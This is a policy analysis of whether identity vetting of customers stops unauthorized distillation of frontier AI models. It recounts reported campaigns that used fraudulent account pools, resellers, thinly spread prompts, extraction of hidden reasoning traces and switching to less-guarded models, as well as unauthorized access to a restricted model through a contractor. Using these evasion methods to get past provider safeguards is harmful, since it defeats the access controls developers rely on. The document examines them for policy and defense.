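# Can vetted customers be used to distill frontier AI models?

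## Distillation, vetted access and what an identity check shows

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student picks up part of the teacher's ability for a fraction of what that ability cost to develop. AI companies routinely do this with their own models, and some do it with a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, have begun to reserve certain models and abilities for vetted customers, meaning organizations or people they have checked first. Their stated reasons mostly concern misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but restricted access may also keep outputs away from rivals who would train on them. How well it does that depends on what the check covers. A passport and a company registration establish who a customer is, but not what the customer, its contractors or a thief with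 its credentials will do with the model's outputs.

### How one model learns from another

The simplest form of distillation is supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on worked examples. A developer sends the teacher a large set of prompts, saves the answers, and trains the student to produce the same answers. For a prompt $x$ and a teacher's answer made up of tokens (words or pieces of words) $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training adjusts the student's weights $\theta$ so as to lower

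$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The sum is small when the student gives a high probability to each next token of the teacher's answer. The formula uses the teacher's text but not its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so a customer who can buy answers has everything it needs from the teacher.

Distillation is therefore different from stealing a model. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimated in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that the weights of a leading model probably take up several terabytes. A thief who copied that file would have the model's full capabilities, while distillation only lets a developer speed up or skip parts of a training process that it must still run itself. Toner counts distillation as one of several threats to American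 AI companies, and recommends countering it with measures that also help against the others, such as sharing threat intelligence. A customer receives only the model's text, which is enough for distillation. A company that distills its own model can also train the student on the teacher's internal probabilities or activations, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers.

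Copying a teacher model's answers is only one way to use it to train a student. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes several others. The teacher can create scenarios and tasks for the student to practice on. It can clean a dataset by removing duplicates and catching subtle errors of reasoning. It can also act as the grader in reinforcement learning, where the student attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Anyone can check a sum, but in CNAS's contrasting example, only a very capable model can judge whether an entire codebase has been converted to another programming language with every feature intact. When the teacher acts as grader, the student trains on its own attempts and the teacher's scores, so the data need not contain any answers written by the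 teacher.

Chinese laboratories have used American models in all these ways, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which attributes campaigns to seven of them. Anthropic reports that one of the seven, Zhipu, had its model Claude write tasks with solutions and tests, filter training data and judge the outputs of other models. Most of the traffic that Anthropic traced to Zhipu over ten days in June was for cleaning material Zhipu had already harvested. Reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer and that providers often hide, are a common target. But each of these requests can also be innocent, as the Frontier Model Forum concedes. A company testing its own customer-service chatbot, for example, may well ask a stronger model to grade the replies.

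### What each level of access checks

Vetting can cover who the customer is, what it wants the access for, and what it does with the outputs. An identity check covers the customer's documents, registration, ownership and location, and a provider (the company that serves the model, whether its developer or a cloud platform) can finish it before the first query. A purpose check covers the intended use and whether actual use matches it. The provider can ask about intended use on a form, but it can observe actual use only once the account is running, and it may never see what the customer does on its own machines with text it has saved.

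Anyone can still open an ordinary account with little or no vetting. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes identity prompts that appear for certain capabilities or during routine integrity checks. Anthropic also requires verification when it sees signs of abuse, such as resale or use from an unsupported country. OpenAI asks for verification before giving access to some products and models, and an organization that fails keeps the access it already had. Ordinary accounts also include access to strong models. Anthropic's Fable models are generally available, and OpenAI lists GPT-6.2 Astra, one of its strongest, with standard safeguards for accounts that have no special approval.

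Under *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI asks a business for its legal name and address, and may also request a tax or registration number, official documents and proof that the applicant is authorized to act for it. The applicant must also describe its "activities or intended use of OpenAI". OpenAI may compare the answers with official records and run a compliance or risk screening. If it also wants to identify a person, it asks for a physical government ID and sometimes a selfie, and each individual can verify only one account or organization. Anthropic collects much the same identity data from businesses through an outside firm, Persona, and says it uses the data only "to confirm who you are" and to meet its legal and safety obligations.

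A commercial contract mainly adds promises. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to a start-up with one API key (the credential that lets software call the model) as well as to a large enterprise, and they set out duties for the customer where one might expect a check by the provider:

- The customer may not train competing AI models or resell the service unless Anthropic expressly approves.
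- It answers for all activity under its account and must promptly report a compromise.
- It must cooperate with reasonable requests to verify its "identity and use of the Services".

The last of these gives Anthropic a right to ask about use, which an identity check does not, though the terms set no schedule for asking. For certain designated models, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* also let it keep and review prompts and outputs, even where it had promised not to store them (zero data retention).

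The restricted programs involve the most checking. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic did not plan to release the model generally because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Access was for defensive work, to find and fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* then announced about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

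In October Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a larger scheme. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the scheme's three tiers, all of which include the newest Mythos models.

| Tier | Who may apply | What Anthropic checks |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Identity or business registration, a description of the security work, and, for organizations, a statement that basic account security is in place |
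| Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | The same, plus evidence of real offensive testing work (accreditations, certified staff or redacted reports, for example) and a statement that the organization runs background checks and controls its devices |
| Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users | The same security controls and more, plus proof of authority to test critical systems, in a review held jointly with the US government |

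Approval covers only an organization's internal work. A firm that wants to serve clients needs separate permission for each service, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let clients prompt the model directly. Participants must also accept data retention unless they have an exemption. Still, the vetted group is now far wider than the one Anthropic picked in April. An independent bug hunter with a passport and a plausible account of their work can apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* also mentions a parallel program for life scientists.

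OpenAI's counterpart is Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak. Applicants to its two tiers, Blue and Red, may have to supply verification details and describe their organization, its cybersecurity abilities and their planned defensive work. Individuals go through a government ID check and a know-your-customer check, and since September 2026 they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, a physical login device, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported. Only organizations can apply to Red, and access to its most specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval. OpenAI forbids members to resell or pass on their access, and says a purchase alone does not guarantee admission.

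Two features of these programs limit what they can do about distillation. First, much of what Daybreak offers is fewer refusals on models that ordinary customers can already use, so a rival who wants GPT-6.2 Astra's general coding ability has little reason to apply. Second, the programs' questions about purpose are about security work. Neither Anthropic's list of what applicants should prepare nor OpenAI's list of what reviewers may request mentions whether the applicant trains AI models. A penetration-testing firm with excellent references could therefore answer every question truthfully and be admitted while developing its own model.

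### The gap that an identity check leaves

Suppose a software company has passed every check. Its registration is in order, its director has shown a passport, its product exists, and the provider has granted it a large quota (a high limit on how much it may use the model in a given time). Its engineers send the model bugs and feature requests all day, and the company keeps the working code that the model returns. That code is what the company pays for, and under Anthropic's terms a compliant customer owns its outputs. But a store of programming tasks with good solutions is also a training set for a coding model. The company could use it to build one, a contractor with a login could copy it, or someone with a stolen key could send their own queries from inside the company's tenant (its account space on the service, with its users, keys and quota). The identity record would be accurate and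 identical in all of these cases.

### Which conduct the definitions forbid

In its plainest sense, unauthorized distillation is any distillation that the teacher model's provider has not permitted, whoever does it. Four narrower definitions are in use, and they differ on whether they would cover the software company above if it trained a rival model in breach of its contract. Three come from Anthropic, the Frontier Model Forum and CNAS. The fourth is in H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which the U.S. House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved in April 2026.

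| Source | What makes the conduct forbidden | Must there be fraud or unauthorized access? | Is a properly admitted customer in breach covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Industrial scale, secrecy and lack of authorization | No, though fraud is typical | Yes, if the extraction is large and covert |
| Frontier Model Forum | Malicious actors replicate a model's capabilities from its outputs, "often" with covert access and "often" in breach of terms | No | Probably, but the wording sets no firm test |
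| CNAS | Extraction at scale through unauthorized access, to develop models for a foreign adversary or entities under its jurisdiction or direction | Yes, but this includes getting round contractual controls | Arguably, and only if the student model serves such an adversary |
| H.R. 8283 | Unauthorized extraction that evades controls, uses false credentials or breaks a no-training term | No, breach of the term is enough | Yes, though only foreign persons count as "entities of concern" |

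Anthropic's wording fits the campaigns it has found, which used fake accounts and stolen credentials. The parts about scale and secrecy are harder to apply to the software company. A firm that quietly trains a small model on a few months of its engineers' transcripts has broken its contract, but few people would call that an industrial-scale campaign.

The CNAS definition is ambiguous about what counts as unauthorized access. It includes "circumvention" of contractual controls, which arguably covers a customer that signs a no-training clause and then trains a model anyway. But it could also be read to cover only customers who gained access by evading a restriction. Under either reading, it also matters who benefits. The definition excludes an American company that distills Claude into its own commercial product, but plausibly includes that company if it builds the model for a Chinese laboratory.

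The bill comes closest to covering the admitted customer. It defines a "model extraction attack" in three alternative ways, the third of which requires no deception, only querying that violates terms that "specifically prohibit" using outputs to train or improve another model. Purpose is rarely stated, so the bill lets officials infer it from the volume and pattern of queries, their concentration on particular capabilities, coordination between accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. However, the government assessment that the bill orders covers only "entities of concern", which must be foreign. An American company that breached such terms would have carried out an "attack" without becoming an entity of concern, whereas a German company would qualify through the breach itself.

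The third route is the contested one. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) considers the bill a good vehicle but wants Congress to fix four shortcomings before moving it forward. The first is that the bill defines extraction too broadly because it relies so heavily on violations of terms of service. The bill's sponsor had kept that wording unchanged in June, when he offered it for inclusion in another measure (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). Limiting the definition to fraud and evasion would meet the objection, but it would leave contract law to deal with a vetted customer who only breaks an agreement. Toner reports that the American companies themselves judged even the fraudulent campaigns to be a breach of their terms because the goal was to train competing models, a reason that would apply equally to a customer who had identified itself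 honestly.

Providers also permit distillation, and some sell it. According to CNAS, OpenAI offers enterprise customers tools for making custom models from its own. Anthropic exempts its fine-tuning services from its ban on training if the customer trains solely to use those services, and its commercial terms allow it to expressly approve other cases. Academic researchers also distill commercial models, which Toner describes as largely accepted if they are not building commercial competitors. H.R. 8283 excludes all training that the owner's terms or express authorization allow. An approved customer and an unapproved one may therefore send the same prompts and save the same answers, and the provider can tell them apart only by comparing each account's traffic with what it has agreed to allow.

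## The case for identity vetting

An identity check can keep out customers who have to lie about who they are, though it cannot establish what a customer will do with a model's outputs. Most of the unauthorized distillation that American developers have described in public came from customers who had to lie in this way. Defenders of vetting can add that Anthropic has reported no distillation attempts against the models it reserves for vetted customers, and that a customer whose identity is known has something to lose if the provider catches it.

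### Campaigns run on false identities

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. It would turn away a Chinese laboratory that gave its real name, whatever the laboratory wanted the model for. To screen out such a laboratory, the provider only needs to establish the buyer's identity.

The laboratories gained access by hiding who they were. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributed over 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and its reply) to three of them: over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The three used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, averaging roughly 700 exchanges per account. They went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 false accounts at the same time.

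By September the totals were much larger. The table gives the figures Anthropic published for five laboratories. Each daily average is the total divided by the number of days in the period, assuming that "May to July" means all 92 days.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million | nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
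| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 | no figure |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 | more than 1,500 |

Together these come to about 190 million exchanges, more than ten times the February total. Anthropic gave no totals for SenseTime and MiniMax, the other two laboratories it named in September.

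Alibaba's campaign best illustrates why identity checks might help. At its peak, it sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. Anthropic banned the first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. A ban does little to stop a distiller that has another account waiting. If each account had required a registered company and a director who had shown a passport, Alibaba could hardly have kept thousands in reserve. Even a check that a determined fraudster can sometimes beat would make every banned account harder to replace.

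OpenAI's experience in the same summer is consistent with this. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the first activity to early July and describes an effort to extract hidden reasoning from the company's models. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reported 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and 15,000 suspicious users by July 28, when OpenAI shut the operation down. The figures for July 24 and 25 average four prompts per user, and spreading a campaign so thinly makes sense only if accounts cost almost nothing. OpenAI tightened its signup controls afterwards. However, it was unsure whether all the activity was connected. It linked only a "core cluster" to people working for Moonshot and, as Johnson pointed out, published no technical evidence for that link.

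In November OpenAI described its enforcement more broadly in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement, says OpenAI was banning thousands of linked accounts a week, sometimes tens of thousands, and that bans rose markedly over the summer. The company wanted distillers to get less material, more slowly and at a higher cost. No company could ban verified businesses at that rate, because there would not be enough of them.

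According to CNAS, Google documented a similar campaign of over 100,000 prompts but didn't say who was behind it. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China). The agencies judge that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness" and date the activity back to at least late 2024.

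The agencies also say that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. Sharing a subscription this way breaks a provider's terms, but it doesn't require an invented person or a stolen card. False identity was therefore the main way to get access, but not the only one.

A more serious problem is that these figures count only what providers caught. CNAS makes the general point that the published figures cover only detected and disclosed campaigns, and it expects the true volume to be far larger. A real software company that quietly saves its own transcripts leaves far fewer traces than a network of thousands of accounts with common payment details and synchronized traffic. The record is good evidence that false identities carried an enormous amount of distillation traffic, but it is very weak evidence of how much came from customers who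 had told the truth about who they were, since they would be mostly missing from it whether they were rare or common.

Still, one detail in the February disclosure favors stricter checks. Anthropic said that fraudsters had most often exploited its routes for educational accounts, security research programs and start-ups, and that it had strengthened verification for all three. Applicants on these routes gain something by claiming a status. Fraudsters used routes where that claim was easy to make, which is a reason to check such claims properly.

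### No reported attempts on the Mythos models

In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that all seven laboratories had targeted its generally available models, and that "we have not observed attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview", which are restricted models. A supporter of vetting would see this as a success.

The best argument for that reading is that distillers want the strongest model they can get. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Zhipu wanted training data on cybersecurity, and Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because it was so good at cybersecurity. Yet Zhipu tried Fable, Anthropic's top generally available model, and then fell back on the older Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model. If access to Mythos had been easy to get, Zhipu would probably have used it instead.

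But the comparison with Fable also weakens the argument. Anyone can use Fable, and Zhipu's attempt is the only distillation case involving it in Anthropic's September report. Anthropic says the attempt failed because Fable's cybersecurity safeguards spoiled the results, and that Zhipu's staff switched models because they thought the safeguards elsewhere were weaker. The campaigns that produced the 190 million exchanges targeted the Opus models. So the fair comparison is between no known attempts on a restricted model and one on a publicly available model with strong safeguards. That difference is too small to attribute to vetting with any confidence.

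There were also few customers to observe. Project Glasswing had about 200 announced members before October. Suppose that some share $q$ of 200 such organizations tried to distill the model, and that Anthropic would notice each attempt with probability $d$. If attempts are independent, the chance of noticing none at all is

$$(1 - qd)^{200}.$$

With perfect detection ($d = 1$), this probability stays above 5% as long as $q$ is below about 1.5%, or three organizations. If Anthropic would notice only one attempt in five, $q$ could be as high as about 7.4%, or roughly 15 organizations, and an absence of reports would still not be very surprising. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has published a value for $d$. It is unlikely that 15 members of a group containing Apple and JPMorganChase were distilling Mythos, but the reason to think so is what we already know about such companies. The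 absence of reports adds little evidence.

The record is also short, at about five months for the older of the two models. Mythos Preview reached its first partners in April 2026, and Anthropic's report covers activity the company disrupted up to August. The record therefore predates the October change that opened the newest Mythos models to individuals who apply. It covers hand-picked companies, so it is a poor guide to how several thousand applicants would behave.

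Anthropic's definition covers only industrial-scale, covert campaigns, so Anthropic could know that a Glasswing member had trained a small internal model on Mythos outputs and still truthfully report no distillation attempts.

Even if vetting did keep the laboratories away from Mythos, that is weak evidence of how well it would work if they had no good alternative. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were on open sale, and were good enough that Alibaba conducted more than 150 million exchanges with them. If American developers restricted all of their best models, the laboratories would have far more reason to seek access through a vetted customer.

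The biology section of Anthropic's report contains a better argument for restricted programs. It describes researchers who used Claude to redesign toxins, in projects that could lead to painkillers or to poisons. Anthropic's classifiers (automated filters that read requests and replies) let most of this work through by design, because the content alone did not reveal what the researchers intended. Anthropic concluded that trusted user programs are the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities. Distillation poses the same problem. Innocent and hostile requests can look identical, so providers also need information about the sender. Anthropic also says that such programs need data retention, which means it does not expect identity vetting to be enough by itself.

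### What a known customer has to lose

Keeping liars out is only part of what an identity check can do. It can also change the behavior of those it lets in, because the provider can punish a customer it can name. A simple model shows when this should work. Take a customer that is deciding whether to distill, and define four quantities:

- $G$ is the gain from distilling: the development time and money saved, minus the cost of the queries and the training.
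- $p$ is the probability of being caught. For the threat to mean anything, the provider must notice the activity, trace it to the customer and be willing to act.
- $L$ is the legal penalty, including damages, fines, sanctions and lawyers' bills.
- $V$ is the value of continued access, over and above what the customer could get from the next-best model.

A customer that complies keeps $V$. One that distills gets $G$ in any case, keeps $V$ with probability $1 - p$, and pays $L$ with probability $p$. It comes out ahead by distilling only if

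$$G + (1 - p)V - pL > V, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad G > p(L + V).$$

In a hypothetical case, distilling would save a company $10 million, a court case would cost it $10 million and losing access would cost it $30 million. The threat of these losses would deter the company if the chance of being caught were above one in four. If distilling would save it $50 million, even certain detection would not deter it, because it could lose at most $40 million.

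The right-hand side is tiny for a laboratory behind a network of false accounts. No court can reach it, so $L$ is close to zero, and $V$ is only the price of a replacement account. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* says the Chinese laboratories face a high expected benefit and a "near-zero expected cost", and argues that better technical defenses cannot fix this. It proposes government sanctions. Identity vetting also raises the right-hand side, but more cheaply. The provider can sue a company that has proved its legal identity, and that company cannot simply come back under another name.

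$V$ is probably the larger term for most vetted customers. A bank that uses Mythos to find holes in its own systems, or a software company whose engineers rely on Claude all day, would suffer badly from a ban, and the provider can impose one without going to court. The threat would be greater if other companies also refused customers banned by one, because $V$ would then include access to every leading American model. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other developers and with cloud platforms, but according to CNAS, legal limits and privacy requirements restrict how far developers can share live signals with each other.

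Successful distillation lowers $V$, however, because a customer that has trained a good enough student needs the teacher less. Developers partly restore $V$ each time they release a better model, as MiniMax's rush to a new Claude model suggests, so the threat of a ban should most deter customers that expect to want the next model too.

Some providers also have more reason than others to carry out the threat. CNAS argues that a developer loses more by helping a competitor than it earns from the competitor's fees. A cloud platform that sells many developers' models doesn't have the same reason to keep any one of them ahead, so it may be slower to drop a large account.

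### The legal penalty

Contract law is the first source of $L$. Using outputs to develop competing products breaks most providers' terms, including OpenAI's, as The Decoder noted when OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing so. These terms give the provider clear grounds to close the account. Winning damages would be harder, because the training happens on the customer's own machines and the provider would have to prove that it took place and then quantify the harm. In *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, Maldonado expects companies that sue over trade secrets to struggle to prove the link between extracted outputs and a finished model's abilities. A company suing for damages under a contract would probably have much the same problem. Vetting helps to the extent that it gives the provider a defendant with a real name and address, often in a country whose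 courts will hear the case.

Criminal law applies more clearly to the fake-account campaigns than to a vetted customer. Maldonado thinks that campaigns with thousands of fraudulent accounts likely violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against unauthorized computer access. Just Security also considers that law a more direct fit than trade-secret law, because the laboratories deliberately used fraudulent credentials. Both doubt that prosecutors could enforce a charge against people in China. Prosecutors could easily find a vetted customer, but it gave its real name and the provider let it in, so the fraud that makes the charge plausible is missing. In 2025, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommended that Congress create new tools to criminalize intentional distillation in breach of terms of service,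 which suggests that breach alone is not already clearly a crime.

Maldonado says that model outputs are not trade secrets, while Just Security calls the question novel. Either way, a provider could not count on winning a trade secret claim.

Sanctions are the heaviest penalty available, and they are designed for foreign laboratories. The Commerce Department can put a company on its Entity List, which restricts exports to it, on "reasonable cause to believe" that it is acting against American security or foreign policy interests. Just Security proposes that the department first list DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. A new emergency order would then target individual executives and engineers, as well as the resellers, and would block all of the laboratories' dealings if they did not stop. The order would also allow sanctions on anyone who gives a sanctioned laboratory material support, which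 might include a vetted customer that passes outputs along.

It is uncertain how much such penalties deter companies. The department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernize China's military, and about a year and a half later Anthropic traced more than 3 million exchanges to it. This is not a direct test, because Zhipu wasn't listed for distillation, but the threat of listing is weaker against a company already on the list. Maldonado suspects that laboratories with state backing may treat sanctions as a normal part of doing business. Press exposure seems to deter companies even less. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) wrote about Anthropic's public accusation against Alibaba in late June, and Anthropic's count of Alibaba's traffic continues into July.

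Congress has considered going further with H.R. 8283, which would use export controls and sanctions to punish foreign distillers. The committee vote on April 22 does not impose penalties on anyone, and according to 新智元, OpenAI was still calling on Congress to legislate in November. Because the bill focuses on foreign entities, it would do little about an American customer even if it became law.

A separate bipartisan bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance against distillation attacks (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, October 2026). Such guidance might raise $p$ in the inequality, but it would not change $L$.

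### When the threat fails

The weakest term is usually $p$. In the invented example above, a customer stood to lose $40 million. If it believes that its chance of being caught is 2%, its expected loss is only $800,000, and distilling is profitable whenever the gain is larger than that. An identity check helps a provider work out whom to hold responsible after it notices unusual use, but does not make it more likely to notice.

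A shell company defeats the other two terms. A firm that exists only to hold an account has no other business for a ban to damage, and probably no assets for a court to seize. Replacing it takes only a registration fee and some waiting. Governments have the same trouble. Just Security cites findings by Kharon, a risk intelligence firm, that Chinese technology companies under government restrictions set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. An ownership check helps if it identifies the real owner, but Anthropic reports that MiniMax ran a reselling business through a company with no obvious links to it. Stricter requirements for a long trading history and real customers make it harder to pass off a new shell as a business, but they also shut out more small, honest start-ups.

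A foreign beneficiary creates a different problem, because the inequality applies only when whoever gains from distillation also bears the risk. Suppose a genuine company has a 10% chance of being caught and $40 million to lose, for an expected loss of $4 million. It has no use for a distilled model, so its $G$ is zero and it has no reason to distill for itself. But if the outputs are worth $20 million to a laboratory abroad, any payment between $4 million and $20 million leaves both of them better off. The provider can still ban and sue the company, but the laboratory keeps the data and can look for another supplier.

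An employee or contractor with a login could also sell the outputs without the company's agreement, and for far less than $4 million, because the company would be the one to lose access and face the lawsuit. The company's reputation and valuable contract would not deter someone using stolen credentials either.

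## The case that vetted customers can still be a source of training data

An identity check is over before the first output arrives, and critics of identity vetting can build a short argument on this:

1. A model's outputs are enough to train another model. Nobody needs the teacher's weights.
2. A vetted customer receives outputs in bulk and can keep them.
3. The provider checks identity before the customer uses the model, and the result does not depend on what anyone later does with the outputs.

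Therefore, passing the check does not prevent distillation.

Some of the evidence that outputs are enough comes from ordinary users. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in one ten-day period and showed them Claude's answers as if its own model, Kimi, had written them. Moonshot kept at least some of these exchanges for training, though the customers were just doing their own work and nobody had designed their requests to train a model. Any company with busy users builds up similar transcripts. They may not be ideal training data, however. Moonshot also recovered Claude's hidden reasoning traces from the exchanges it had saved, which suggests that it found the visible answers less useful on their own.

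Customers also differ in how likely they are to collect model outputs in bulk. A bug hunter working alone may never collect enough to interest a rival, while a large software company might do so in its ordinary work.

Repeating the check would not solve the problem of timing, because a second look at the director's passport would show the same passport. If the result can change because of how the customer uses the model, the provider is running a purpose check.

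An identity check cannot guarantee that no vetted customer will distill a model, but that does not mean many do. If 1% did, a program of 200 customers would contain two distillers, and a program of 5,000 would contain 50. Deterrence may keep the share very low, and only actual cases can show how large it is.

The strength of the evidence varies across the published cases. Some rest on an allegation by a competitor or by the company that suffered the loss. An admission is stronger evidence, because the person making it usually has a reason to deny the conduct. Proof would require records that outsiders can examine, such as a provider's logs matched to a student model's training data. Nobody has published such proof against a vetted customer.

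### The customer itself

In August 2025 Anthropic revoked access to Claude for OpenAI, a customer whose identity was never in doubt. Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*, reported that Anthropic did so after discovering that OpenAI engineers were using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to test the forthcoming GPT-5. An Anthropic spokesperson called this "a direct violation of our terms of service". OpenAI had also connected Claude to its internal tools through developer access, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, which relayed reporting by WIRED. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the access as industry-standard benchmarking and safety work, and Anthropic was willing to let access for benchmarking continue.

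Anthropic accused OpenAI of breach of contract, not distillation. An engineer who asks Claude Code to fix a bug in a competing product may well be breaking Anthropic's terms, but the answer trains a model only if someone adds it to a training set. The case shows that a provider can accuse a fully identified customer of breaking a rule about what its model may be used for, and close the account in response, but it is not evidence that OpenAI trained on Claude's outputs.

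Benchmarking, which both companies regard as normal, poses a problem for identity vetting. A benchmark run leaves the tester with a file of prompts and Claude's answers, the same form as a fine-tuning dataset. OpenAI then chooses, on its own machines, whether to compare its model with those answers or train on them.

Elon Musk has made the clearest admission of distillation by the head of an American laboratory. On April 30, 2026, OpenAI's lawyers asked Musk, who was suing the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, whether his own AI company, xAI, had distilled OpenAI's models. Musk first called distillation a "general practice" among AI companies and then said xAI had "partly" done it, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk admits xAI used OpenAI models for Grok training*. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) called this perhaps the biggest revelation of the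 trial up to that point.

Musk's admission is hard to doubt because it embarrassed his own company in front of its rival's lawyers. The distillation was unauthorized unless OpenAI had given permission. xAI is an American company with a famous owner, so a rule against customers in China would not have excluded it.

But "partly" could refer to a small experiment or to a main source of training data for xAI's Grok models. It is also unclear whether xAI used a company account, its employees' personal subscriptions or transcripts bought from someone else. This would be a case of an openly identified customer distilling only if xAI used a company account. Musk's remark that the practice is general is less trustworthy than the admission, because it made xAI's conduct look normal.

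Data vendors, a less visible kind of customer, sell AI developers the examples, tasks and graded answers used in training. They can have real staff and offices and a good reason to subscribe to a frontier model. A vendor that uses Claude to write this material supplies its buyer with data for distillation, even if the vendor never trains a model itself.

*大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, describes an industry in which vetted customers could easily become a source of training data. Vendors pass a 5-million-yuan order down through so many subcontractors that the price at the bottom is 1.5 to 3 yuan per item, or roughly 20 to 40 US cents. At those rates, a worker can hardly afford to write good answers by hand, and a chatbot's answers cost almost nothing. Only the first 5% of the data is carefully made, and the rest is padding. The article also lists stolen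 data and intercepted API traffic among the industry's abuses.

That last step is an inference from the prices, and the chatbot could just as well be a free Chinese model as Claude. Buyers have started to test vendors' data by training with and without it, and they blacklist vendors whose data does not help. This should drive out padding, but not good answers copied from an American model, which might pass the test easily.

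American vendors sell to Chinese laboratories too. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling firms. Some vendors also supply simulated environments for models to practice tasks in. This shows a large legal trade in training material, but not that any of the material came from Claude or GPT. Training on work that human experts produce from scratch isn't distillation.

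One vendor, Mercor, has faced a more direct accusation. According to a Russian news report, Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, the founders of Micro1 and Scale AI criticized Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. Mercor's chief rejected the charge that the company was helping to copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Micro1 and Scale AI compete with Mercor, so their founders have an interest in making the allegation.

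### Contractors, applications and routing services

A company that passes the check shares its access with people the provider hasn't vetted, including contractors' employees and users of an application the company has built on the model.

Unauthorized use of Claude Mythos Preview shows how quickly access can spread. On April 21, 2026, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the restricted model since April 7, the day Anthropic announced it. They got in partly through one member's job at a contractor for Anthropic, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* (2026). The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that the group supported its story with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report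 of access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence that its core systems or anything else outside that environment was affected.

Nothing in the reporting points to distillation. Bloomberg's source, also cited in Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), said the group described its motive as curiosity and had used the model regularly, but not for cybersecurity. The contractor was one of a small number of outside firms that help Anthropic develop its models, and was not working for a vetted customer.

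The case matters because a customer's contractors similarly have working access based on someone else's reputation. If Anthropic learned of the group only from Bloomberg, strangers had been using one of its most restricted models for two weeks without the company noticing.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software firm Contrast Security, thought a leak was nearly inevitable. Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, that thousands of people across the admitted companies probably had access. Some invented numbers show why that matters. If 3,000 people have access, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does is

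$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{3000} \approx 0.95.$$

However, an outsider with a borrowed login is far from running a distillation campaign. Lindner also said that if a random online forum could get in, China must already have done so, but that is a guess, and no evidence has appeared to support it.

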